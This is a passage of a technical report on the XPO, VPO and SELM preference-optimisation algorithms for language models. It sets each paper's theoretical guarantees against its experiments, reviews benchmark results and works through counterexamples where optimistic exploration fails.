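The strength of the guarantee depends on C_cov, which Xie and colleagues do not estimate for a real language model. If the model class is flexible enough to concentrate on any one of N responses, C_cov is close to N, which is astronomically large when every possible text counts as a response. They point out that C_cov can be much smaller when the policies resemble one another or remain random. With this theorem, the difficulty lies in the structure of the model class instead of the reference policy, which is an improvement if that structure keeps C_cov small.

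### Where the proof needs a fixed second sampler

Define the error of a policy's implicit reward as

e_π(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y).

By the definition of J, J(π) = −E_π[e_π]. For the optimal policy, e_π⋆ equals −β log Z(x) for every response, so its average is the same whichever policy generates the responses. For any policy ν this gives

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β E_ν[log π − log π⋆] + ( E_π[e_π] − E_ν[e_π] ).

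The bonus controls the first term if it uses responses from ν. The second term is the error in the implicit reward difference between a response from π and one from ν. A comparison label gives information about this kind of difference, so the proof takes ν to be the second sampler.

π_t minimises the loss over a set of policies that includes π⋆, so its loss is no higher than π⋆'s. A statistical argument turns this into an upper bound on the sum of the first term and the squared errors on past pairs. This argument introduces the factor e^(2R_max) when it converts errors in preference probability into errors in reward.

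What remains is a mismatch in time. The shortfall of π_t depends on its error on new pairs, with one response from π_t, while the labels constrain its error on old pairs, with one response from an earlier policy. The sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC) measures how often a policy can be right about the old pairs and wrong about the new ones. It is the largest value, over all sequences of policies, of

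Σ_t (mean error of π_t on new pairs)² / max(V_max², total squared error of π_t on old pairs).

The most general theorem in the paper allows any rule for choosing the second sampler and replaces C_cov with the SEC. Since the bound is proportional to √(SEC/T), it is useful only if the SEC grows more slowly than T.

A lemma supplies the missing step: if the second sampler is a fixed policy ν, the SEC is at most a constant times C_cov log T. Its proof compares the probability of a pair (y, y′) now with its average probability in earlier rounds,

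π_t(y) ν(y′) / average of π_i(y) ν(y′) over i < t.

The factor ν(y′) cancels, leaving a single-response ratio that coverability can bound. When the second sampler changes every round, the factor does not cancel, and the old data must cover the two responses jointly.

With (π_t, π_t), the bound can be vacuous for many rounds even when C_cov is small. Suppose two responses, A and B, have the same reward and π_ref generates each half the time. The policy class contains π_ref and two other policies, one that generates A with probability 1 − η and one that generates B with probability 1 − η, where η is small. If π_t alternates between these two, drawing both responses from π_t compares A with A, then B with B, and so on. These pairs don't constrain the implicit reward difference between A and B, but a new pair with one response from π_t and one from the previous policy depends on it. Each round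 therefore adds about 1 to the SEC until pairs of A with B start to appear, which takes about 1/(2η) = exp(V_max/β) rounds. Until then, the SEC is about T and the bound is vacuous, although C_cov is below 2. Under (π_t, π_ref), half the pairs compare A with B from the start.

This calculation shows that the lemma cannot extend to (π_t, π_t). XPO might still work under that scheme, because it might never produce such a sequence of policies.

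### The scheme in the experiments

The preprint deals with the second response in four places:

| Part of the preprint | Source of the second response | What Xie and colleagues state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discussion of the algorithm | π_t | Exploration can fail at small β, even if π_ref has good coverage |
| General theorem | Any rule | The guarantee depends on the SEC |
| Lemma on the SEC | A fixed policy | The SEC is at most about C_cov log T |
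| Details of the experiments | π_t | They used this setting to train the models |

Xie and colleagues warn in the main text that drawing both responses from π_t "can lead to degenerate behavior". They write that this can be shown, but they do not include the proof. They also write that guarantees hold for some samplers that change over time, such as a random choice among all the policies so far. This is plausible, because the mixture can still produce responses from earlier policies, but their lemma and worked examples all assume a fixed sampler.

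The experiments use an instance of the general algorithm, so the general theorem formally applies to their sampling scheme. However, the paper gives no useful bound on the SEC for (π_t, π_t), and the example with A and B shows that coverability alone cannot provide one. The main guarantee, which is stated in terms of C_cov, therefore does not cover the models trained in the experiments.

Xie and colleagues do not explain the choice. One possible reason is that they built on the pipeline of Dong and colleagues, which already drew its responses from the current policy. Another is that the reference policy's responses would have predictably lost many comparisons by the third round, when the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was about three times the reference policy's. Later work proved a lower bound for (π_t, π_ref) too, so the scheme in the experiments may well be the better one in practice.

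### Other differences from the theorem

Training ran for three rounds, each with a large batch of response pairs for a set of about 20,000 prompts. The general algorithm computes the bonus on a separate set of responses drawn from the second sampler. The experiments computed it on the preference data instead, so the bonus lowered the probability of both winning and losing responses. The example in which online DPO fails requires a KL strength below 0.087, and the experiments used a value just above that, 0.1. The limit would be higher if the gap between the rewards were wider than the example's ½.

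For stability, Xie and colleagues clipped log(π/π_ref) in the bonus to between −500 and 500, citing the theorem's assumption on V_max as motivation. At β = 0.1, a limit of 500 corresponds to V_max = 50, so the clipping affects only extreme values.

The bonus strength α was 10⁻⁵ in the first round, 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the second and zero in the third, whereas the theorem keeps it constant. The second round was the only one in which XPO combined an active bonus with pairs that the theorem's scheme would not have produced. In the first round π_t is π_ref, so both schemes draw the same kind of pair, and in the third there is no bonus.

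The bonus was also weak. At the start of training, the DPO loss acts on the log-probability of each response with a weight of β/2 = 0.05. If the code combined the two terms as the formula does, the bonus acted with a weight of 0.00001, 5,000 times smaller. A small α is consistent with the theorem, in which α shrinks like 1/√T. But while even a tiny bonus changes the exact minimiser wherever the labels leave the policy undetermined, as in the two-response example, it may not change the result of a training run with a limited number of gradient steps.

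### Why the bonus has no initial gradient

Suppose a round of training starts from π_t, the policy that generated the round's responses. Write the policy as π_θ, with θ standing for the network's weights and θ_t for their starting values. The expected gradient of the bonus at θ_t is α times

E[∇ log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇π_θ(y|x)/π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0.

At first, then, the bonus's gradient is zero on average, and the nonzero gradient from a particular batch is sampling noise.

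The bonus does have an effect later in the round. The average of log π(y|x) over responses from π_t is highest when π = π_t, which is where training starts. Once the DPO loss has moved the policy, the bonus pushes it further from π_t. That push depends on how the DPO loss has already changed the policy, so it does not target the responses whose rewards are most uncertain. Two later algorithms, GEB and DEPO, were motivated by other criticisms of this kind of bonus.

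The algorithm in the theorem has the same zero gradient in its first round, when π_t and π_ref coincide. From the second round on, its bonus still uses responses from π_ref, but training starts from a different policy, so the expected gradient is generally nonzero. The expected gradient in the experiments would also generally be nonzero if a round reused responses from earlier rounds or started from a different model.

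Exact optimisation avoids the problem because the minimiser can be far from the starting point, but gradient descent may take very long to get there. In the two-response example, suppose the learner adjusts only the log-odds of *a*. Each *b* in the data raises the log-odds by α times the current probability of *a*, which starts at ε. If the data contain only *b*, the policy needs about 1/(αε) unit-size steps to move away from its starting point, and that number is again exponential in 1/β. The bonus therefore removes the exponentially long wait for data, but the optimiser still takes exponentially long. A real network shares its weights across responses and need not behave like this. Still, the example is consistent with Xie and colleagues, who expect optimisation to get harder as β approaches zero.

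### The results

The base model was Dong and colleagues' supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and their preference model supplied the labels. Each pair consisted of two responses, without best-of-8 selection. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same setup and α = 0.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
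| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO finished 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 2.3 ahead on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift scores on these benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, and the table has only one run of each method. If 95% of differences between two seeds fall within 3.5 points, a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A true gain of 2 points would then reach two standard errors with about four runs per method.

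XPO was slightly behind after the first round and ahead after the next two, as one would expect if exploration lowered quality early but produced better data. Chance could easily produce the same pattern, and the small weight of the bonus makes that explanation more likely.

Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. XPO ended 3.0 points ahead of the DPO baseline on GSM8K and less than a point ahead on each of four other academic tests. On GSM8K, the baseline lost all of its first-round gain and ended slightly below the base model. The baseline was ahead on four further tests in the appendix (ARC-C, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande), by 2.05 points on TruthfulQA and by less than a point on the others. Across all nine tests, XPO averages 59.61 and the baseline 59.47.

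Xie and colleagues also compare XPO with the final model of Dong and colleagues, which used four times as many generated responses. XPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0 (29.35 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1). Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that XPO needs less data. But the DPO baseline, which used the same number of responses as XPO and no bonus, also beat Dong and colleagues' model on Arena-Hard (24.9 against 23.1), so most of the reduction in data came from something XPO and the baseline shared.

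XPO and its baseline both drew their pairs from (π_t, π_t), so the experiment is a fair test of the bonus, apart from the shortage of runs. It doesn't test the sampler in the theorem, which neither method used after the first round. Testing both would require running each sampling scheme with and without the bonus, using several seeds for each of the four combinations.

### The published version

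The ICLR version removes the experiments and the appendix that describes them. Xie and colleagues write that "the focus of this paper is purely theoretical", and they now claim the first "simple" algorithm of its kind instead of the first "practical" one, though they still call XPO highly practical. The algorithm, the warning about (π_t, π_t) and the lemma for fixed samplers are unchanged. The removal of the experiments is the only reason the published paper contains no mismatch between theorem and experiment.

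A new theorem deals with large batches, which brings the analysis closer to the way people train models. With K comparisons in each of T rounds, the bound is, up to constants,

V_max C_cov / T + (V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( C_cov log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / (KT) ).

The number of policy updates needed for a shortfall of ε now grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but each update needs a larger batch. The bound's first term does not shrink as the batch grows. With three rounds, as in the preprint, that term is V_max C_cov/3, so the bound guarantees little unless C_cov is very small. This theorem also assumes a fixed second sampler, so it would not have covered the removed experiments even with many more rounds.

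### The version in TRL

Many people will meet XPO through TRL, a public library from the company Hugging Face for training language models on preferences and rewards. The documentation for TRL's implementation, *XPO Trainer*, says that the program records separate average scores for "model completions" and "reference completions" during training, and counts how many responses from each source ended properly. This suggests that TRL uses the (π_t, π_ref) scheme, as in the theorem.

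The default α is 10⁻⁵, which matches the first-round value in the preprint's experiments. Those experiments drew pairs from (π_t, π_t) in later rounds. Users can lower α over time by supplying a list of values, one per epoch. Hugging Face labels the trainer experimental and gives an example that trains a 0.5-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs, but it doesn't compare the result with online DPO. The page also reproduces the preprint's abstract, including a sentence reporting better sample efficiency in a preliminary evaluation. That evaluation used the other sampling scheme, and the published paper no longer contains the sentence.

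The name XPO can thus refer to two algorithms that sample the second response differently. When a later paper uses XPO as a baseline, as Chen and colleagues do, readers cannot tell from the name alone which sampler it used.

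## VPO and SELM: other differences between the analysed and the tested algorithm

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM, in the same week of May 2024 as XPO. Both algorithms add nearly the same bonus to DPO as XPO does. VPO's summarisation experiment follows the sampling scheme of its theorem but uses a calibration policy that the theorem rules out. SELM's experiments differ from its theorem in the responses, the training data and the reference policy.

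### Deriving the bonus from a calibration policy

Let J⋆(r) be the highest value of the objective J that any policy can reach if r is the true reward. Adding 100 to every reward raises J⋆(r) by 100 but leaves the likelihood of the labels unchanged, so an optimistic learner that maximises likelihood plus αJ⋆(r) could increase its rewards without limit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by allowing only reward functions whose average over the responses of π_cal is zero.

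The same restriction makes the bonus cheap to compute. Let π_r be the best policy for r. The derivation of XPO's bonus works just as well with responses from π_cal in place of π_ref, and because their average reward is now zero, it gives

J⋆(r) = −β E[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

VPO therefore minimises

L(π) + αβ E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal,

where L is the DPO loss. The bonus pushes the policy away from the responses that π_cal generates. If π_cal is π_ref, this is XPO's bonus, apart from a factor of β that XPO absorbs into α. For offline training, Cen and colleagues reverse the sign, so that the term discourages optimism about responses missing from the data.

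### VPO's theorem and the cost of its sampling scheme

In each round of VPO, the current policy generates both responses, and the next policy minimises the loss above on all the comparisons so far. The theorem assumes that the reward is linear in d known features, each feature vector having length at most 1. It also assumes that the weight vectors, true and estimated, have length at most C, so every reward lies between −C and C. Up to constants and logarithms,

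Regret(T) ≤ exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT),

where κ is the largest value of π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which is 1 if the two policies coincide.

For C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^12, or about 163,000. With ten features and κ = 1, the bound then guarantees an average shortfall of 0.1 only after about 26 trillion rounds. At β = 1 the factor is about 20, and the same calculation gives about 400,000 rounds.

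Most of the factor comes from the sampling scheme. The regret depends on errors in the reward difference between a response from π_t and one from π_cal, because the bonus measures rewards relative to π_cal, but the labels compare two responses from the same policy. To convert between the two kinds of pair, the proof multiplies the squared error by the largest possible ratio of π_cal to the policy that generated the data, which can be κe^(2C/β). Taking the square root gives e^(C/β), about 22,000 in the example. The other factor, e^(2C), comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid and is 7.4.

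If π_cal supplied the second response, the proof would not need this conversion, and the factor of e^(C/β) would disappear. XPO's theorem avoids the factor in this way. Xie and colleagues pointed out in their preprint that VPO's guarantee depends exponentially on the KL strength, while XPO's does not. Li and Yan later showed with a counterexample that the mismatch between bonus and comparisons can make VPO itself explore inefficiently.

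### The bandit tests

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on two synthetic bandit problems, in which a response is one choice from a short list. The first had a single prompt and ten responses, with true rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The second had varying prompts and 50 responses, with rewards linear in ten features computed by a fixed neural network. Both experiments used π_cal = π_ref, as the theorem permits, and collected five samples per round. In each round, the program took 20 gradient steps instead of finding the exact minimiser.

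Averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable α had slightly more regret than a maximum-likelihood baseline in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as exploration should produce. Of the paper's tests, these are the closest to the analysed algorithm.

The test problems are also easy for passive exploration. In the ten-response problem, π_ref gives every response a probability of at least 3.9%, so ordinary sampling soon finds all of them. β was 1 in that problem and 5 in the other. At β = 1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of 2.7 relative to π_ref. The tests therefore do not cover small values of β, where VPO's bound becomes very large and deliberate exploration matters most.

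### The summarisation experiment

The first online language-model experiment trained a small model, PaLM 2-XXS, to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger model, PaLM 2-XS, was used to label the responses and to evaluate the results. The policy generated new responses throughout the 5,000 training steps, so each step corresponds to a round. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, as in the theorem, and β was 0.1. Even with a single feature and C = 1, the theorem would guarantee only that the average shortfall after 5,000 rounds is at most about 2,300, for rewards between −1 and 1.

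The analysed and tested algorithms used different calibration policies, π_cal. The theorem requires "a fixed calibration distribution independent of the algorithm". In the experiment, Cen and colleagues kept a buffer of labelled pairs and took π_cal to be the distribution of the losing responses. The policy being trained generated those responses, so their distribution depends on the algorithm and changes during training.

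It also changes what the bonus does. In the first training step, π equals π_ref and the policy has generated both responses. Winners and losers together are then ordinary draws from π, so the average gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) add up to zero. The expected gradient of the DPO loss becomes

−(β/2) E[∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)] = β E[∇ log π(y_l|x)].

If the bonus uses losers from the same policy, its expected gradient is αβ E[∇ log π(y_l|x)], which has the same direction as the expected gradient of the DPO loss and is exactly α times as large. With α = 0.1, adding the bonus is equivalent at this point to giving the DPO loss 10% more weight. The gradients diverge later, as the policy moves and the buffer fills with older responses. But the bonus still lowers the probability of responses already known to have lost, which could help even without any exploration.

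Cen and colleagues tried α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, dividing each by the square root of one plus the number of training steps completed. By the last step, the larger value had fallen to 0.0014. The theorem keeps α constant within a run, but its weight relative to the average loss also shrinks as 1/√T, so this schedule is consistent with the analysis.

VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than online DPO's, especially with the larger α, but ended higher. In direct comparisons at the end of training, VPO beat online DPO, and the larger α did better. Cen and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to more diverse data and the final gain to better coverage. An experiment with π_cal = π_ref would have tested that explanation more directly, because the bonus would have contained no information about which responses had lost.

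### How far VPO's theorem could stretch

Cen and colleagues describe their choice of π_cal in an appendix but do not discuss its conflict with the assumption, though they list a finer analysis of the calibration policy as future work.

Most of the proof would still hold if the calibration policy changed between rounds. The bonus depends on the gap between J⋆(r) and the average of r over π_cal's responses, and adding a constant to r does not change this gap. Each round can therefore have its own π_cal, but κ becomes larger. If a policy π generates both responses, the probability that the loser is a given response y is at most 2π(y|x). However, the buffer holds losers from many earlier policies, and each of these policies can make a response up to e^(2C/β) times as likely as π_ref does. In the worst case κ is 2e^(2C/β), which raises the factor in the bound from 163,000 to about 5 billion, so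 the extended theorem would be valid but even less informative.

A changing calibration policy may still be a good idea. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that restates VPO's theorem, warns that a fixed π_cal can hinder exploration. The textbook also presents Li and Yan's refinement, which calibrates to the current policy and avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β.

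The training data are harder to reconcile with the proof. In the theorem, each new policy must fit all earlier comparisons, which limits how often it can be wrong. In the summarisation experiment, the buffer supplied data for the bonus, but the DPO loss apparently used only the newest pairs. A single gradient step on new pairs may not preserve the fit to old ones. Computing the DPO loss on the buffer as well would bring the experiment closer to the theorem.

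### SELM's objective and its later theorem

SELM reaches the same bonus without restricting the reward functions. It maximises, over r,

−L(r) + α max_π { E[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, y comes from π and y′ from π_ref. A constant added to every reward cancels in the difference, so inflating the rewards gains nothing. The inner maximum is the average of β log Z(x) minus the average reward of π_ref's responses. For DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), Z(x) is the sum of π(y|x) over all responses, which is 1, so the first part vanishes. What remains is the DPO loss plus αβ E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref, which is VPO's loss with π_cal = π_ref.

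The first version of SELM had no sample-complexity result, as Xie and colleagues noted at the time. Zhang and colleagues added a regret bound in the second version with XPO's proof technique, and they state that the technique is not their own contribution. The bound is

Regret(T) ≤ √( d_PGEC · exp(2R_max) · T · log(|Π|/δ) ), up to constants,

where d_PGEC plays the same part as the SEC in XPO's analysis and is roughly d for log-linear policies with d features. The exponent looks better than XPO's, but substituting the stated parameters into the preceding line of the proof gives exp(4R_max) under the root, with a factor of β in front. The dependence on R_max is then the same as in XPO's theorem.

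The theorem applies to a "theoretical version" of the algorithm in an appendix. The experiments ran the version in the main text:

| Step | Algorithm in the proof | Algorithm in the experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts in each round | One new prompt | One portion of a fixed dataset |
| Responses | One from the current policy and one from π_ref | One from the current policy and two from the dataset |
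| Feedback | The labeller compares the two | A ranking model orders all three, and training keeps the best and the worst |
| Data for the DPO loss | All rounds so far | The current round |
| Responses in the bonus | From π_ref | From the current policy |
| Reference policy | The same throughout | The newly trained policy takes over after each round |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions are "a bit different" and that the theoretical one is closer to XPO. They single out how SELM constructs its pairs but do not discuss the discarded data or the changing reference policy.

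The pseudocode of the theoretical version also resets the reference policy at the end of each round, a step probably left over from the practical version. Followed literally, this step would make the latest policy generate both responses, the (π_t, π_t) scheme, but the proof requires the same reference policy throughout.

### Mixing stored and new responses

The dataset, UltraFeedback, has about 61,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response written by various language models. In each round, SELM generates one more response to each prompt, and PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter ranking model, orders the three responses.

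Stored responses from other models can help with exploration, as the teacher's responses do in Direct Nash Optimization. But the training pair does not always include the new response. If all three responses are equally good and the ranking is random, the new response comes second a third of the time. The pair then consists of the two stored responses and contains no feedback on the policy's own output.

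As in the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the same ranking selects the pair and labels it, whereas the theorem assumes labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

SELM could be modified to have a guarantee while still using the stored responses. XPO's lemma allows the second response to come from any fixed distribution, such as a random choice among the stored responses to a prompt. SELM would have to compare its new response with a stored response chosen at random, train on that comparison whatever the outcome, and apply the bonus to stored responses. When tuning their iterative DPO baseline, Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that always kept the new response in the pair, replacing either the winner or the loser. Ranking the new response together with the two stored ones worked better, so changing SELM to match the theorem more closely in this respect might lower its scores.

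### Resetting the reference policy

The change of reference policy is a deeper problem, because it alters the goal of training. Suppose every round estimates the reward perfectly and finds the exact optimum. The first round gives π_1 ∝ π_0 exp(r/β). The next starts from π_1 and gives π_2 ∝ π_1 exp(r/β) = π_0 exp(2r/β), and after t rounds

π_t ∝ π_0 exp(t·r/β).

After t rounds, the policy is the optimum for the original reference policy with a KL strength of β/t. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000 after one round and by about 10 trillion after three. With enough rounds, the policy almost always produces the response with the highest reward.

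The theorem measures regret against the best policy for a fixed penalty, but a resetting algorithm moves further from π_0 than that policy does. Suppose π_0 generates two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.1. The best policy then picks the better response 73% of the time. After many resets, the algorithm's policy picks it nearly always, and its penalised reward is about 0.03 below the best policy's in every round. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T even though it has learnt the rewards perfectly. No change to the constants would make the theorem cover this case. A suitable guarantee would have to measure reward without the penalty, or the improvement from one policy to the next.

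*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) draws the same distinction between fitting a target defined by a fixed reference and improving the policy in successive steps. An algorithm that uses new responses can do either. An online version of IPO samples from the current policy but keeps its reference fixed, while Direct Nash Optimization resets its reference.

Resetting the reference also has risks that the perfect-reward calculation leaves out. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy labels distort one policy, the distortion enters the next objective through the reference and may grow over the rounds. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that when preferences form a cycle, iterative DPO with a moving reference and on-policy sampling can oscillate instead of converging. The Bradley–Terry model excludes such cycles, and SELM's three rounds are too few to show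 long-term oscillation, so its experiments could not show how serious these problems are.

The reset also affects the bonus. If training continues from the latest policy, π equals π_ref at the start of every round, so the bonus's gradient is initially zero on average, for the same reason as in XPO's experiments.

### Results on chat benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, after a preliminary round of DPO, and Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds each. Their iterative DPO baseline used the same stored responses and resets but omitted the bonus. Cen and colleagues ran a second online experiment with a similar pipeline on Zephyr and took their DPO figures from Zhang and colleagues. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

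| Model and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr, iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| Zephyr, VPO | 22.53 | 21.84 | 22.15 |
| Zephyr, SELM | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama 3, iterative DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
| Llama 3, SELM | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

SELM scored 16.2 points above the original Zephyr model and 11.8 above the original Llama model, but most of both gains came from iterative DPO. SELM beat iterative DPO by 2.1 points on Zephyr and 1.5 on Llama. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, it led by 0.15 and 0.07. In direct comparisons, SELM on Zephyr also beat iterative DPO trained on twice the data.

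The second version's caption describes the scores as averages of three runs, but the text mentions averaging only for MT-Bench. If a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, as estimated for XPO, the AlpacaEval margins would be about 1.9 and 1.4 standard errors with three runs per method, or 1.1 and 0.8 with one.

Zhang and colleagues tried four values for the bonus coefficient α and chose 0.001 for Zephyr and 0.0001 for Llama. They report that on Zephyr, 0.0001 made SELM behave much like iterative DPO. Sensitivity to α may differ between models, but such a small coefficient makes it less likely that the bonus caused the gain on Llama.

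The evidence for VPO is weaker. Its best score beats the best DPO score by 0.34 points, and after three rounds DPO is ahead by 0.04. Cen and colleagues tried two ways of forming pairs, one with stored responses and one with two new responses, and reported the better checkpoint. The copied baseline did not have this advantage. Both of VPO's AlpacaEval scores for the second round, 21.84 with length control and 18.78 without, match SELM's to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a transcription error. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) later compared XPO, VPO and SELM in the same three-round pipeline, as part of a criticism of the bonus they share.

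## Two counterexamples: how the choice of responses can prevent learning

VPO's guarantee contains a factor exponential in 1/β, and XPO's contains one exponential in R_max. In September 2025, Li and Yan proved that these factors at least partly reflect slow learning, not just loose proofs. For each sampling scheme, they built a problem with one prompt and three possible responses in which an optimistic learner can keep generating poor responses for exponentially many rounds. The learner optimises its objective exactly in every round, so neither failure comes from a bad optimiser.

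### Example 1: VPO never compares the responses it is uncertain about

VPO draws both responses from the current policy and measures rewards relative to a fixed calibration policy. In the first example, response *a* has reward 1, and *b* and *c* have reward 0. The reference policy generates each a third of the time, so coverage is good. The calibration policy generates *a* more than half the time; in the simplest case, it always does. The learner's only prior information is that rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The example uses R_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

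Training starts from the uniform policy. With probability 4/9, neither response in the first pair is *a*. The label then gives no information about the reward of *a*, and the bonus alone determines the estimate. The bonus is proportional to the best achievable value of the objective minus the average reward of π_cal's responses. For the true rewards, this difference is

0.1 × log[(e^10 + 2)/3] − 1 = −0.11.

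For the false estimate that gives *a* a reward of 0 and the other two a reward of 1, it is

0.1 × log[(2e^10 + 1)/3] − 0 = 0.96.

Both estimates fit the label equally well, so the learner prefers the false one for any positive bonus strength. Since *a* is the zero point, the only way to be optimistic about *b* and *c* is to be pessimistic about *a*. (If *b* has just beaten *c*, the learner may lower its estimate for *c*, but Li and Yan prove that it still sets *a* to 0 and at least one of the others to R_max.)

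In round 2, the policy therefore generates *a* with probability at most 1/(2 + e^10), or about 1 in 22,000. The second pair almost certainly lacks *a* too, so the learner is in the same position as after round 1. The bonus keeps favouring *b* and *c* because their rewards relative to *a* are uncertain, but the comparisons involve only *b* and *c*, so the uncertainty remains.

With probability at least 4/(9e), or about 0.16, this lasts for ½ exp(R_max/β) rounds, about 11,000 here. By the proposition, the shortfall stays above 1/2 throughout. A direct calculation gives at least 0.93, compared with 0.56 for the initial uniform policy, so the bonus has made the policy worse than choosing at random. Pairs drawn from π_ref would have included *a* with probability 5/9.

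The example limits how much Cen and colleagues' theorem for VPO can be improved. Regret is at least T/2 after 11,000 rounds, so the factor multiplying √T must be at least 52, and in general it must grow like exp(R_max/(2β)). The theorem's factor is 163,000 for C = 1 and the same β, so the proof may well be loose. But no proof can make the factor polynomial in 1/β for every calibration policy that the theorem allows.

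Here R_max is the reward range the learner allows for, which can be wider than the true range. With the same true rewards and R_max = 2, the failure can last about 240 million rounds.

The proposition doesn't cover calibrating to π_ref, as Cen and colleagues did in their bandit tests, but learning can still get stuck in that case. Suppose the first pair is *b* against *c*, which happens in two runs out of nine, and *b* wins. With a uniform π_cal, the optimistic objective is highest when *b* has reward 1 and the other two have 0. The next policy generates *b* more than 99.9% of the time, so almost every later pair is two copies of *b*. The ten-response test could not easily get stuck like this because its β was large relative to the rewards, whereas the proposition requires R_max/β to be at least 3.

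### Example 2: opponents that almost always lose

A natural fix is to draw the second response from π_cal, so that the labels measure the same differences as the bonus. This works immediately in Example 1, because more than half the pairs then include *a* as the opponent, and *a* beats *b* or *c* 73% of the time. XPO's theorem uses this design with π_cal = π_ref.

Li and Yan's second example shows what goes wrong when the reference policy π_ref is weak. Response *a* has reward R_max, *b* has R_max − 2, and *z* has 0. The reference policy generates *a* and *b* with probability 1/κ each and otherwise generates *z*. We set R_max = 10, κ = 10,000 and β = 1.

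The opponent is *z* in 99.98% of rounds. It loses to *a* with probability 0.99995 and to *b* with probability 0.9997. After a few hundred rounds, *a* and *b* will most likely have won every comparison with *z*. The likelihood is then highest when both have the maximum reward of 10, and the bonus also pushes both estimates up. The learner therefore treats *a* and *b* as equally good and generates each 41% of the time, while the best policy generates *a* 63% of the time and *b* only 9%. This is the saturation problem from the start of the report, and here no bonus strength can fix it.

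Two events can break the pattern. About once in 5,000 rounds, π_ref generates *a* or *b*, and about once in 6,400 rounds, *z* wins. The chance that neither happens in 10,000 rounds is about 0.029, and half of all runs last about 2,000 rounds before either does. Until then the shortfall is 0.38 per round. The proposition claims less, a shortfall of at least 0.01 for min(κ, ½ exp(R_max)) rounds, again 10,000 here, with probability at least 1/64. (The proof in the appendix uses R_max − 1 as the reward of *b*, where the example has R_max − 2. This makes wins for *z* look rarer than they are, but the figure of 0.029 uses the correct reward and is still above 1/64.)

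Comparing *a* and *b* directly would quickly show which is better, because *a* wins 88% of the time. The current policy often generates both, so drawing both responses from π_t would produce this pair in a third of rounds. The scheme that fails in Example 1 handles Example 2 easily, and vice versa. An experimenter who switches schemes loses a guarantee and faces different bad cases, which may be more or less common in practice.

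### Why XPO's theorem survives

Example 2 may look like a refutation of Xie and colleagues, who proved that XPO finds a near-optimal policy under the scheme that fails here. Their theorem does apply to the example, and coverability is at most 3 because there are only three responses. But the bound has a factor of exp(2R_max), which is about 485 million at R_max = 10. With V_max also equal to 10, and leaving out constants, coverability and logarithms, the bound on the shortfall after 10,000 rounds is

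20 × 485,000,000 / √10,000 ≈ 97 million.

A shortfall of 0.38 is well within that. By the same formula, the theorem promises a shortfall below 0.01 only after about 10^24 rounds.

If κ is large enough, the number of comparisons the (π_t, π_ref) scheme needs in the worst case grows at least like exp(R_max), and XPO's theorem guarantees that something like exp(4R_max) is enough. VPO's bound depends exponentially on terms such as R_max/β, but XPO's does not, although Li and Yan attribute this dependence to the earlier algorithms as a group. Example 2 does not show that XPO needs such a factor.

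### Comparing each policy with the one before

Li and Yan's remedy changes both the sampling scheme and the calibration policy. In round t, the algorithm draws one response from π_{t−1} and one from π_t. It then fits the next reward function to all the labels so far, with a bonus calibrated to π_t, and takes the best policy for that reward function as π_{t+1}. The bonus favours responses whose rewards are uncertain relative to those of responses from π_t. The next round collects labels on this difference by comparing a response from π_{t+1} with one from π_t.

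In Example 1, suppose the policy has settled on *b*. The bonus now measures rewards relative to *b*, so a high estimate for *a* increases the bonus, and no label contradicts that estimate. The next policy generates *a* about half the time or more, and the next pair is likely to contain both *a* and *b*. In Example 2, successive policies soon generate both *a* and *b* often enough to compare them directly.

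The proof makes the match between bonus and data precise. Let r_t be the fitted reward function behind π_t. Since r_t scores at least as well on the optimistic objective as the true reward r, the shortfall of π_t is at most

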